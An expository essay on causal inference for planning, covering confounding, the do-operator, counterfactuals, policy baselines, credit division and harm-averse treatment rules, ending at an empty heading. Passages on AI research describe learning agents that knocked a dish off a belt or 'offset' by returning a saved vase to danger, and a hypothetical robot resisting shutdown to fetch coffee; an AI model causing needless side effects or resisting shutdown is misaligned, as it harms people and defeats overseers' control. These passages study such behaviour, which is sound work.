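# Forecasting what will happen versus judging what an action changes: intervention and counterfactual reasoning in planning

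## Forecasts, interventions and counterfactuals: the basic distinctions

Causal inference is the study of what actions bring about. Statisticians, economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers all work on it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces it to the 1920s, especially to the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. Much of the field concerns the gap between predicting what will happen and knowing what difference an action would make. A person can predict very well without knowing this, because good predictions rely on regularities that hold while everyone acts as usual, and an action can break them. A *forecast* is a probability for an outcome, given what the forecaster knows, and it does not single out any action. Planning requires comparing the world in which an agent acts with the world in which it does not.

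The two can differ widely, as in an invented hospital with one disease and one treatment. Of every 1,000 patients, 400 arrive severely ill and 600 mildly ill. The doctors can see the difference, and they treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Of the severe patients, 50% die with the treatment and 70% die without it. For mild patients, the rates are 10% and 20%. Severity is the only thing that influences both the doctors' choice and the patient's survival.

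| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 320 | 160 | 50% |
| Severe, untreated | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Mild, treated | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Mild, untreated | 480 | 96 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 324 | 32.4% |

One might ask four questions about a treatment and the patients who may receive it. What will happen to the next patient? What should an observer expect on seeing that a patient got the treatment? What does the treatment cause? What would have happened without the treatment to a particular patient who got it and lived?

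If we know nothing about the next patient, the probability that they will die is 32.4%. This is the forecast, P(Y), where Y is death, and it is enough for some decisions, such as how many beds to staff.

Now suppose a billing clerk sees that a patient was charged for the treatment. Of the 440 treated patients, 172 (39.1%) died, compared with 152 of the 560 untreated patients (27.1%). These percentages are *conditional forecasts*, P(Y | X), where Y is death, X is the treatment and the bar means "among the cases in which". The clerk should therefore expect a higher risk of death for a patient who was charged for the treatment than for one who wasn't.

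The *effect* of the treatment is the difference between the outcome under one intervention and the outcome under the other. If the hospital treated everyone, 50% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones would die, which makes 200 deaths plus 60 per thousand patients, or 26%. If it treated no one, there would be 280 plus 120, or 40%. Treatment therefore lowers the death rate by 14 percentage points. Yet the death rate is currently 12 points higher among treated patients than among untreated ones. An administrator who read that conditional forecast as an effect would get the sign wrong and withdraw the treatment, and deaths would rise from 324 per thousand to 400.

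The reversal occurs because about 73% of the treated patients in the table are severe, compared with 14% of the untreated. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome, so receiving the treatment is partly a sign that a patient is severe.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose notation most of the field now uses, compares observing a barometer reading with setting the barometer to that reading by hand in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013, first published in 1994). Ordinary probability theory has only one way to update on the fact that the barometer reads x, so it would treat the two cases alike, even though only the observed reading is evidence about a storm. A probability distribution over the states of the world determines how to revise one's beliefs after every possible observation, but not after an action.

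### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Getting from the table to 26% and 40% required an assumption about what causes what. The usual way to write down such an assumption is a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects, with no cycles. The hospital's graph has three arrows, severity → treatment, severity → death and treatment → death. The missing arrows matter at least as much. Only severity has arrows to both treatment and death, so anyone who draws this graph is claiming that the two have no other common cause.

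A *structural causal model* puts equations behind the arrows. With Z for severity:

Z = f_Z(U_Z)

X = f_X(Z, U_X)

Y = f_Y(X, Z, U_Y)

Each U stands for background factors determined outside the model, such as a doctor's habits or a patient's constitution, and the model includes a probability distribution over them. The U's are the only source of randomness, so once their values are fixed, the equations determine every other variable.

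*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines an *intervention* as a change to these equations. The operation do(X = 1) replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves the others alone. On the graph, it cuts every arrow into X. The doctors no longer look at severity before they treat, so treatment no longer carries information about severity. Economists were already modelling interventions as altered equations in the 1940s, before this notation existed, and Strotz and Wold named the operation "wiping out" in 1960.

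The arithmetic follows from the cut. In the hospital as it normally runs, the joint probability of severity, treatment and death is a product of three factors:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

The middle factor is the doctors' practice of treating the severe more often. An intervention removes it. Adding up what remains over the possible values of severity gives the *adjustment formula*:

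P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

For treatment this is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26, and for no treatment 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.40. The review by Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), *Causal Inference*, sets this sum beside the corresponding one for plain association, and the comparison is instructive, because the conditional forecast is almost the same expression:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

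The adjustment formula and the conditional forecast use the same death rates but weight them differently. The adjustment formula uses the share of severe cases among all patients (40%), while the conditional forecast uses the share among patients who got the treatment (73%). The conditional forecast is therefore 0.5 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.391.

The error can also make a harmful drug look good. Bareinboim and colleagues build a model in which doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that, in this model, occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not. But if everybody took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest. Under the doctors' existing practice about 44% of patients survive, more than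 under either blanket rule, because the doctors use the symptom to direct the drug towards people it helps. An average effect compares two uniform interventions, and a *policy*, a rule for which action to take in each situation, can beat both. A planner who looked only at the average effect would ban the drug, and survival would fall to 40%.

This reasoning assumes that the intervention leaves the other equations unchanged. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy and note that it can fail, for example when giving a treatment changes how patients behave or how the outcome is measured. At the hospital, treating all 1,000 patients might exhaust the nursing staff. The 10% and 50% death rates would then no longer apply, because they come from a time when 440 patients got the treatment.

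Some statisticians doubt that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. Andrew Gelman (2019) raises this doubt in his review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, though he agrees with Pearl that drawing causal arrows and estimating effect sizes are separate jobs. A standard example is the effect of obesity on heart disease. A person can stop being obese through diet, surgery or illness, which presumably affect the heart differently, so "set obesity to zero" does not pick out one intervention. Pearl rejects the conclusion that such things cannot be treated as causes. In *Sufficient Causes* (2019) he treats the oxygen in a room as a cause of a fire although nobody would ever manipulate it, and calls the opposing view untenable. The dispute matters less for planning than for science in general, because an agent's options are things it can do, and if two ways of doing something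 have different consequences, the agent can list them as two options.

### Potential outcomes

Many statisticians and most medical researchers work without graphs, in a language that the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced for experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational data in 1974. Each patient has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), what happens to her with the treatment, and Y(0), what happens without it. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). No study design can reveal both outcomes for the same person, because researchers can observe only the one that matches what the doctors did. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they estimate the average effect over a population instead.

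On this view the hospital has a missing-data problem. Its files contain Y(1) for 440 patients and Y(0) for the other 560. To find the average of Y(1) over all 1,000, the hospital has to estimate the 560 missing values. It assigns the 80 untreated severe patients the death rate of treated severe patients, 50%, which adds 40 deaths to the 160 on file. It assigns the 480 untreated mild patients the rate of treated mild patients, 10%, which adds 48 deaths to the 12 on file. The total is 260 deaths among 1,000 patients, or 26%, the same as before.

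Filling in the blanks this way is valid if, among patients of equal severity, the doctors' choice is unrelated to how the patient would fare under either option. Wang and colleagues call this condition no unmeasured confounding, or ignorability. The method also requires that each severity group include both treated and untreated patients, that the treatment come in only one version, and that no patient's outcome depend on who else is treated. Vaccines violate the last requirement because vaccinating one person also protects the people nearby.

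The two languages translate directly into each other. In the structural model, Y(1) is the value of f_Y(1, Z, U_Y), the death equation with the treatment set to 1. For a question like the average effect of a treatment, the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. Potential outcomes are a clear way to state what one wants to estimate, and graphs make it easier to argue about whether the assumptions hold.

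### When observing and intervening agree

If the hospital had assigned the treatment by lottery, severity would not have influenced who received it. The treated and untreated groups would both be 40% severe, and the conditional forecasts would be 26% and 40%. With no confounder, P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are equal, which is why randomised trials work. The lottery physically replaces the equation for X with a source of chance unrelated to the patient.

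The two also agree once every confounder is on record and the forecaster conditions on it. Among severe patients the treated die at a rate of 50% and the untreated at 70%, and those figures are both conditional forecasts and predictions of what treating or not treating a severe patient would do. Pearl states the general rule in his 1994 paper. Given the value of X and of all the direct causes of X, it is superfluous to find out whether X came about naturally or by outside intervention. (That is the position of an outside observer; whether an agent in the middle of deciding may count its own choice as evidence is a separate dispute.)

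Conditioning on every available variable can introduce bias. Pearl's *back-door criterion* is a test for whether a set of variables is sufficient to condition on. The set must block every path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action, and it must contain no effect of the action. Suppose an analyst at the hospital compared treated and untreated patients only among those who ended up in intensive care. If the treatment keeps many people out of intensive care, the treated patients who still end up there will be unusually frail, and the comparison will make the treatment look worse than it is, a bias that was not in the raw records.

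Collecting more records does not help when they all omit a confounder. Imagine that nobody at the hospital wrote down severity. The files then show 440 treated patients with 172 deaths and 560 untreated patients with 152. Another hospital, where doctors assign the treatment by lottery and it really does raise the death rate from 27.1% to 39.1%, would produce the same files. Ten million more records would estimate these two rates to several decimal places but would fit both hospitals equally well. Economists distinguish this *identification* problem from the statistical problem of a small sample.

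From the files alone, we can conclude only that the treatment's effect lies somewhere between lowering the death rate by 42 percentage points and raising it by 58. The first figure applies if all 560 untreated patients would have lived with the treatment and all 440 treated patients would have died without it. The second applies if all 560 would have died with the treatment and all 440 would have lived without it. These bounds hold however the doctors chose whom to treat, but they are too wide to help anyone decide whether to treat.

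Narrowing them requires a different kind of data, such as a trial or a record of severity, or a further assumption. Occasionally a causal graph makes it possible to estimate the effect even when the confounder is unobserved. Pearl's example is smoking and lung cancer, where the tobacco industry had suggested that a gene might cause both the craving and the disease. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene does not directly affect the tar, we can estimate the effect of smoking on tar, estimate the effect of tar on cancer while adjusting for smoking, and combine the two without observing the gene. The estimate depends on there being no other route from smoking to cancer, which observational records alone cannot confirm.

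### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts these questions into three levels, informally called seeing, doing and imagining. *Association* covers what we can infer from an observation about something else, and includes both the forecast and the conditional forecasts. *Intervention* covers what would happen if someone acted. *Counterfactual* questions concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates association with what a symptom indicates about a disease, and intervention with whether an aspirin will cure a headache. Bareinboim and colleagues give a counterfactual example, in which a patient's headache has gone and the patient wonders whether the aspirin was the reason.

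Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse because both involve a world that may never exist. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) explains that interventional questions typically look forward from present observations to the results of an action, while counterfactual questions look back at past events and consider how else they might have gone. Wang and colleagues borrow an example from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads rather than tails doesn't change your expected winnings, and the same would be true tomorrow. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer.

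Each level also requires a richer model than the one below. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), association requires only a joint probability distribution, interventions require a graph whose arrows represent causation, and counterfactuals require the deterministic equations that those arrows represent.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, then with probability one the facts at a lower level do not determine all the facts at the level above. For association and intervention, the result holds without exception. Whatever the true model, some other model matches it on every observable frequency but differs on the result of some intervention, as with the two hospitals with identical files. Ibeling and Icard (2021) use topology to reach a similar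 conclusion in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a topologist's term for a negligible one.

These theorems show that the causal graph can't be inferred from data alone. But if the graph is right and includes every common cause, observational data determine the result of every possible intervention, as they did in the hospital example through the adjustment formula.

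### Computing a counterfactual

That leaves the patient. She was severely ill, the doctors treated her, and she lived. Would she have died without the treatment?

The 70% death rate among untreated severe patients is the right figure for the next severe patient if the doctors leave her untreated. It doesn't fit this patient, because she has already survived the disease with treatment, and patients who do so are hardier on average than severe patients as a whole.

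To use this information, one needs a model of how individuals respond. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013), another paper from 1994, reduces all the background factors to a few response types. For a treatment that a patient either gets or does not get, and an outcome of life or death, there are four types. Some patients die either way, some live either way, the treatment saves some, and it kills some. If it kills nobody, the death rates determine how many patients belong to each of the other three types. Of 100 severe patients, 50 would die with the treatment and 70 would die without it. So 50 die either way, the treatment saves 20, and the remaining 30 live either way.

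Pearl's procedure now has three steps.

1. Infer the background facts from what happened (he calls this abduction). She lived with the treatment, so she is not among the 50 who die either way. She is one of the other 50, of whom the treatment saves 20 and 30 would live regardless. That the doctors treated her adds nothing, because among severe patients their choice is unrelated to response type.
2. Change the action. Replace the equation for treatment with X = 0, and keep the updated beliefs about her type.
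3. Predict again. Without the treatment she dies if she is one of the 20 and lives if she is one of the 30. The probability that she would have died is 20/50, or 40%.

The whole difference between 70% and 40% comes from the inference in the first step. The same step accounts for the whole difference in an example from Pearl's *Sufficient Causes*. A fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, and each is present with probability one half. If the two are independent, striking a match starts a fire half the time. But if a room has no fire, that is some evidence that it lacks oxygen, and the chance that a match would have started a fire there is only a third. If oxygen and a struck match are always present or absent together, intervening to strike a match still starts a fire half the time, but in a room without a fire, a match could not have started one.

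The 40% depends on the assumption that the treatment kills nobody. Without that assumption, 100 severe patients could include 20 who die either way, 50 whom the treatment saves and 30 whom it kills. As before, 50 would die with the treatment and 70 without it, but every treated survivor would owe her life to the treatment, so the answer for our patient would be 100%. Anything from 40% to 100% fits the death rates. A perfect randomised trial would not narrow the range, because it measures only the two death rates, which are the same in both populations. The populations differ in how the two potential outcomes are paired within each person, and nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person.

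Balke and Pearl make the same point with an example about a party. Bob does what Ann does 90% of the time, whether she goes or stays away. Tonight both are absent, and we want to know the probability that Bob would have come if Ann had. If his exceptions come from illness or a deadline, it is about 90%. If they come only from occasional anger at Ann, which makes him do the opposite of what she does, it is 100%, because his absence tonight shows that he isn't angry. The frequencies are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on why Bob sometimes doesn't do what Ann does.

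Because of this, some statisticians prefer not to rely on the third level. The usual structural model assumes that the background factors of different variables are independent of one another. Wang and colleagues calculate that with one confounder, one action and one outcome, each taking two values, this assumption imposes 104 restrictions beyond what an estimate of the average effect requires. Most of them are untestable even in a randomised experiment. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl replies that the functional relationships come from ordinary scientific knowledge of how things work, as with oxygen and fire, and that a ban on such questions would stop people from asking what caused the fire. Both sides can be right about different cases. The mechanism of fire is well understood, but usually no one knows whether a new drug ever kills a patient who would otherwise have lived, so the answer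 about the treated survivor should be the range rather than 40%. The doctor deciding about the next severe patient can leave that question open, because the relevant comparison for her choice is 50% against 70%.

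## Which world without the action? Choosing the baseline

In the hospital, "without the treatment" clearly meant that the doctors leave the patient alone and the disease takes its course. In most decisions, "without the action" is more ambiguous. It might mean the world as it was before the action, or the world as it would otherwise have become. Effects measured against these two *baselines* can differ in size and even in sign.

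Suppose the factories in a region emit 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and emissions are falling by 50 tonnes every year because old plants are closing. The government introduces a rule, and five years later annual emissions are 600 tonnes. Comparing emissions before and after the rule suggests that it cut them by 400 tonnes. But they would have fallen to 750 without it, so the rule cut them by only 150. If the industry had instead been growing, and emissions would have reached 1,300 tonnes without the rule, then holding them at 1,000 would be a cut of 300, even though a before-and-after comparison would show no effect.

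Government guidance requires the with-and-without comparison. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines the baseline as its best assessment of how the world would evolve without the proposed regulation. If an industry is already shrinking or moving overseas, analysts must include that in the baseline. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, calls the baseline "business as usual" and warns that this does not mean doing nothing, since people and public bodies will keep pursuing their aims with the budgets they have. Outcomes that would have happened anyway are *deadweight* (250 tonnes in the example) and the rest are *additional* (150). The *Magenta Book*, a companion manual on evaluation, separates tracking whether a hoped-for change occurs from finding out what caused it. A department could meet its target of 400 tonnes even though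 its rule caused only 150 of them.

An ordinary forecast cannot serve as the baseline either, because it already includes the chance that the government will act. If forecasters put that chance at 80%, their average prediction will be 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 750 = 630 tonnes, so the rule will seem to remove only 30 tonnes.

The right baseline is a prediction of what would happen without the action. Nobody will observe that world if the action goes ahead, which leaves plenty of room for error and wishful thinking. Exaggerating the harms of business as usual makes any intervention look good. Sometimes one baseline isn't enough. When the EPA repealed a rule in 2019 on which waters federal law protects, it didn't know how many states would keep the old standard on their own. The estimated effects depended greatly on that number, so the EPA calculated them against several baselines.

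### Baselines for an agent that keeps acting

A regulation is a single decision, but for an agent that acts thousands of times, "without the action" could mean without its latest step or without everything it has ever done.

Researchers met this problem when they tried to build agents that do a task without needless damage along the way, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest path. Nobody can list every possible kind of damage in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty for changing the world from the agent's reward:

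r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β weights the penalty. Their preferred d, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline state. They trained simple learning agents in small grid worlds and varied the baseline.

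The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent was switched on. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, no one can restore the starting state, so the penalty counts the meal as damage, which is the before-and-after mistake again. Agents with this baseline and the relative-reachability penalty learned to knock the dish off the belt.

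The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. This baseline causes a problem in another grid world, where the belt carries a vase towards a drop and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Offsetting did not occur when the penalty counted only irreversible losses, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

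Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed the *stepwise inaction baseline* in 2019. This baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing at the current step, given everything it had already done. Once the vase is off the belt, it would stay off if the agent did nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Every penalty Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline produced good behaviour in both the sushi and vase worlds.

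In its simplest form, though, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the comparison happens one step later, while the vase is still intact. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the break too. The remedy is to simulate both worlds forward, with no further action in either, and compare the results. This requires a good model of the environment, and the agents in these experiments had a perfect one.

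Doing nothing can also be a bad choice. A driver on a winding road who does nothing will crash, so an agent judged against that baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee all over the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving, and Krakovna and colleagues see no easy way to define an equivalent for every task.

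An agent is sometimes right to undo its own effects. If it has left a tap running, doing nothing from this step on will flood the kitchen, so a stepwise penalty on all change would penalize the agent for turning the tap off. The inaction baseline would give it a reason to turn the tap off, for the same reason that it made other agents put the vase back. The two cases differ because people want the vase whole and the kitchen dry, and a baseline contains no information about what people want. The stepwise comparison with simulation is the natural one for choosing the next step, since the agent cannot change its past. To decide whether the agent was worth switching on, the right comparison is with the world in which it never acted, where the saved vase counts as a good effect of the agent.

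### When someone else would have done it

Two advisers warn a mayor about a flood. The mayor would evacuate the town on either warning, and the evacuation saves 100 lives. If adviser A had kept quiet, the mayor would still have evacuated, so the effect of A's warning is zero. The same is true of B's. But if both had kept quiet, 100 people would have drowned. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In the related case of *pre-emption*, B stays silent because A has already spoken, but would otherwise have warned the mayor. A's effect is again zero, even though the mayor heard only A's warning.

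For planning, the zeros are correct. If A can be certain that B will warn the mayor, A should spend the time on something else. The EPA applies the same reasoning when it tells analysts to include regulation of an industry in the baseline if a court or a state is certain to impose it anyway. But if both advisers reason this way, neither will warn the mayor. Each zero is correct only if the other adviser speaks, so adding the two zeros does not give the effect of both staying silent.

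The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot alone leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither X nor Y did wrong. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who together bring about an outcome are the smallest group such that the outcome would not have happened if they had all acted differently. In the flood, that group is A and B.

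There can be more than one smallest group. If three advisers give warnings and the mayor needs at least two, any two of them could have prevented the evacuation by staying silent, so three different pairs fit the definition. Parfit's rule also doesn't help A decide what to do. Belonging to a group that saved 100 people gives A no reason to repeat a warning the mayor is sure to get from B.

Another proposal is to divide the credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a formula in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over all the possible orders. With two people, and v for the lives that a given set of warnings saves, A's share is

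φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

When either warning is enough, this is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. When the mayor acts only if given two warnings, it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50.

| | Either warning is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lives lost if only A is silent | 0 | 100 |
| Lives lost if both are silent | 100 | 100 |
| A's Shapley share | 50 | 50 |

The shares always add up to the total, whereas the individual effects sum to 0 in the first column and 200 in the second. People who contribute equally also get equal shares. These properties are useful for dividing a prize. But A's share is 50 whether A's silence would lead to 100 more deaths or none, so it is a poor guide to whether A should speak.

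Parfit gave an example against using shares in this way. Four people are needed to work a lift that will save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of them, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person will take your place at the lift. If you credit yourself with a quarter of the miners, you will stay at the lift because 25 is more than ten, and ten people will die who could have been saved. A Shapley share among the five available rescuers would be 20, which is also more than ten, so you would make the same mistake.

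Shapley shares also depend on which people are counted. Nobody leaves town without the mayor's order. If the mayor is counted too, the mayor's share is 67 lives and each adviser's falls from 50 to 17, even though nothing about the flood has changed.

The UK government's Green Book advises against dividing credit in one such case. A new railway's value comes from its stations, track and signals working together, so, according to the guidance, assigning part of that value to the signals is neither credible nor useful. When one rule contains several provisions, the EPA asks for the effects of each provision separately and of all of them jointly. For the flood, this means reporting three numbers: 0 for A, 0 for B and 100 for the pair. This seems better than a single share because a planner can use all three.

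### What a trial leaves open

Suppose a randomised trial finds that 50% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. The treatment might affect nobody, or it might cure half the patients, who would otherwise have stayed ill, and harm the other half, who would otherwise have recovered. Dawid and Senn (2023) explain in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the probability that a treatment benefits a patient, minus the probability that it harms the patient, equals the average effect. Here the average effect is zero, so the two probabilities are equal, but they could be anything from 0 to 50%. As with the treated survivor in the hospital, a larger trial would not narrow this range.

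Another approach gives a figure in the middle. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study models in which chance still affects the outcome after every relevant fact about the patient is fixed. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery, with or without treatment. On their definition, the probability of harm is the chance that a patient would recover untreated and fail to recover when treated. The two outcomes are independent, so this is ½ × ½ = 25%, even though the treatment changes nobody's chance of recovery.

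Data from outside the trial can sometimes narrow the range. If patients who choose for themselves whether to take the treatment all recover, then nobody is beyond help, and the only population that also fits the trial is one in which the treatment cures half and harms half. Mueller and Pearl (2022) use examples like this in *Personalized Decision Making* to argue for combining trials with observational records. The inference is valid only if the people in the trial and the records are alike. Dawid and Senn doubt that they ever are, and cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, which consisted of two trials with nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two trials differed markedly at the start, and outcomes differed between the trials even among patients who got the same drug, lumiracoxib.

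### Do decisions need counterfactuals?

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that decisions don't need counterfactuals. A doctor should estimate how likely patients with the same observable characteristics are to recover with the treatment and without it, then choose the option with the higher chance. Among all rules that use the same information, this one produces the most recoveries. Dawid thinks a patient's outcome under the other option should play no part in the decision, because nobody ever observes it.

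Mueller and Pearl want doctors to look at benefit and harm separately. Watson and Beckers write the idea as a rule, with λ for how much extra weight harm receives:

treat if P(benefit) > (1 + λ) · P(harm)

As Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, point out, Dawid's rule is the special case in which λ is zero.

Dawid and Senn show that a larger λ can lead to fewer recoveries. In an example they take from Mueller and Pearl, 49% of men recover with a treatment and 21% without it. Among men who chose for themselves, 70% took the treatment, and 70% of both takers and refusers recovered. Together these figures fix the probability of benefit at 49% and of harm at 21%. With λ = 2, benefit would have to exceed 63%, so the doctor withholds the treatment, and recoveries fall from 49% to 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) conclude in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*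 that if the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the counterfactual rule.

The same records imply that men who would choose the treatment never recover without it, and that men who would refuse it never recover with it. If a doctor follows each man's own choice, 70% recover, more than under either blanket rule. She needs to know only the treatment's effect in each of these two groups, not individual counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove that the two kinds of analysis always agree on whether the data reveal harm. In Watson and Beckers's account of the result, data that prove the treatment harms some patients also show a negative average effect among those who would take it or those who would refuse it.

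In the remaining cases, harm is possible but unproven. Dawid and Senn object that the harm-averse rule is mostly useless there because nobody knows P(harm). Watson and Beckers answer that an upper limit is often enough. For a treatment with the same 49% and 21% recovery rates, λ = 2 permits treatment if P(harm) is below 14%. In their example, the trial data alone are consistent with a P(harm) of up to 21%. Adding a set of observational records lowers this limit to 16%, which is still too high to settle whether to treat. If one also assumes that the treatment lowers nobody's chance of recovery, the limit drops to 11.5% and the rule favors treatment.

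But if the treatment lowers nobody's chance of recovery, it is odd to count any harm against it, because the harm is due to luck, as with the coin flips. Watson and Beckers accept that a λ chosen for deterministic patients is too strict here and suggest lowering it.

The more serious difficulty is that the rule measures harm against a baseline of withholding treatment. Suppose the men in Dawid and Senn's example were already getting the treatment as standard care, and their doctor was deciding whether to stop it. Stopping would benefit 21% and harm 49%, so a doctor following the rule would continue. With the same facts and the same λ, the doctor would therefore withhold the treatment where it is new and continue it where it is standard. Someone who thinks that harming a patient is worse than failing to help one may accept this, but that is a moral position that no data can support or refute.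 Dawid and Senn are right for a doctor who wants as many patients as possible to recover.

Their argument is about decisions, but people also ask about the past. Whether to blame an adviser for a death depends partly on whether the patient would have lived with different advice. Pre-emption complicates this test. If we blame or praise people only for outcomes that would not have occurred without them, A gets no credit for the evacuation because B stood ready. Theorists of causation commonly address this by holding B's actual silence fixed and asking what would have happened if A had been silent too.

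*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention with a different comparison. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action also guaranteed to bring the outcome about. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage standing, so he intended to collect it. But if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

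The test also counts means to an end as intended. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, since it would not resist if staying on were guaranteed. But suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, and no single one of these would be enough to make her give. Guaranteeing any one of them might not stop her from giving, so Ward and colleagues test sets of outcomes together and require the smallest set that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good.

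These counterfactuals are easier to check than the ones about patients, because they concern how the agent would choose in a changed situation, according to its own beliefs, and one can often change the situation and rerun the software. Ward and colleagues turn this into a behavioural test, which they apply to learning agents and language models. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the agent always adapts optimally to the change. If an agent doesn't notice that its coffee is guaranteed, it will keep resisting the off switch, and the test will miss an intention the agent had.

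## Judging recommendations by effect rather than by risk

Choosing a treatment requires an estimate of its effect, but some decisions need only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with an umbrella and a rain dance. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only the chance of rain, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain.

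Suppose a commuter would pay $1 to avoid carrying an umbrella and $10 to avoid a soaking. She should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 10%. Now suppose a rain dance costs $100 and rain would be worth $1,000 to a village. The dance is worth paying for if it raises the chance of rain by more than 10 percentage points, whether that chance starts at 5% or 60%.

Kleinberg and colleagues write the distinction as a derivative. With X for the action, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff, which depends on both, the gain from a little more of the action is

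dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the change in payoff when the action changes but the outcome stays the same. For an umbrella, this is positive in rain and negative in dry weather, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The second term is the change in payoff that results from the action's effect on the outcome. It is the product of ∂Y/∂X, which is how much the action changes the outcome, and ∂π/∂Y, which is how much each unit of that change is worth. Estimating ∂Y/∂X requires causal inference. The second term is zero for an umbrella because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. For a rain dance, the first term is zero, or a constant that doesn't depend on the weather if we count the dancers' fee. Many decisions involve both terms.

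Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The pain and the cost (about $15,000) come at once and the benefit comes over years, so an operation on someone who soon dies is futile. They took 98,090 operations from 2010, trained a model on two thirds of them using 3,305 variables from insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Of all patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the riskiest 1%, the rate was 44% according to the paper's table. (The text gives 56%, but 44% fits better with the statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all futile operations.) They then simulated giving the riskiest 10% of patients' operations to eligible patients of median risk who had not had surgery. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but it would also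 postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

This counts as a pure prediction problem only because π already includes the causal facts. Kleinberg and colleagues take it as known that surgery relieves pain, and their argument also requires that it help frail patients about as much as others. They check the second point indirectly, by showing that physiotherapy, joint injections and visits to a doctor for joint pain don't vary significantly with predicted mortality. They also exclude deaths in the first month, because the operation may have caused some of them. Their other examples of prediction problems include identifying the young people at highest risk so that social programmes can target them. The case for treating this as pure prediction is much weaker, because such a programme, unlike an umbrella, is supposed to change the outcome that the model predicts.

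### When the riskiest patients gain the least

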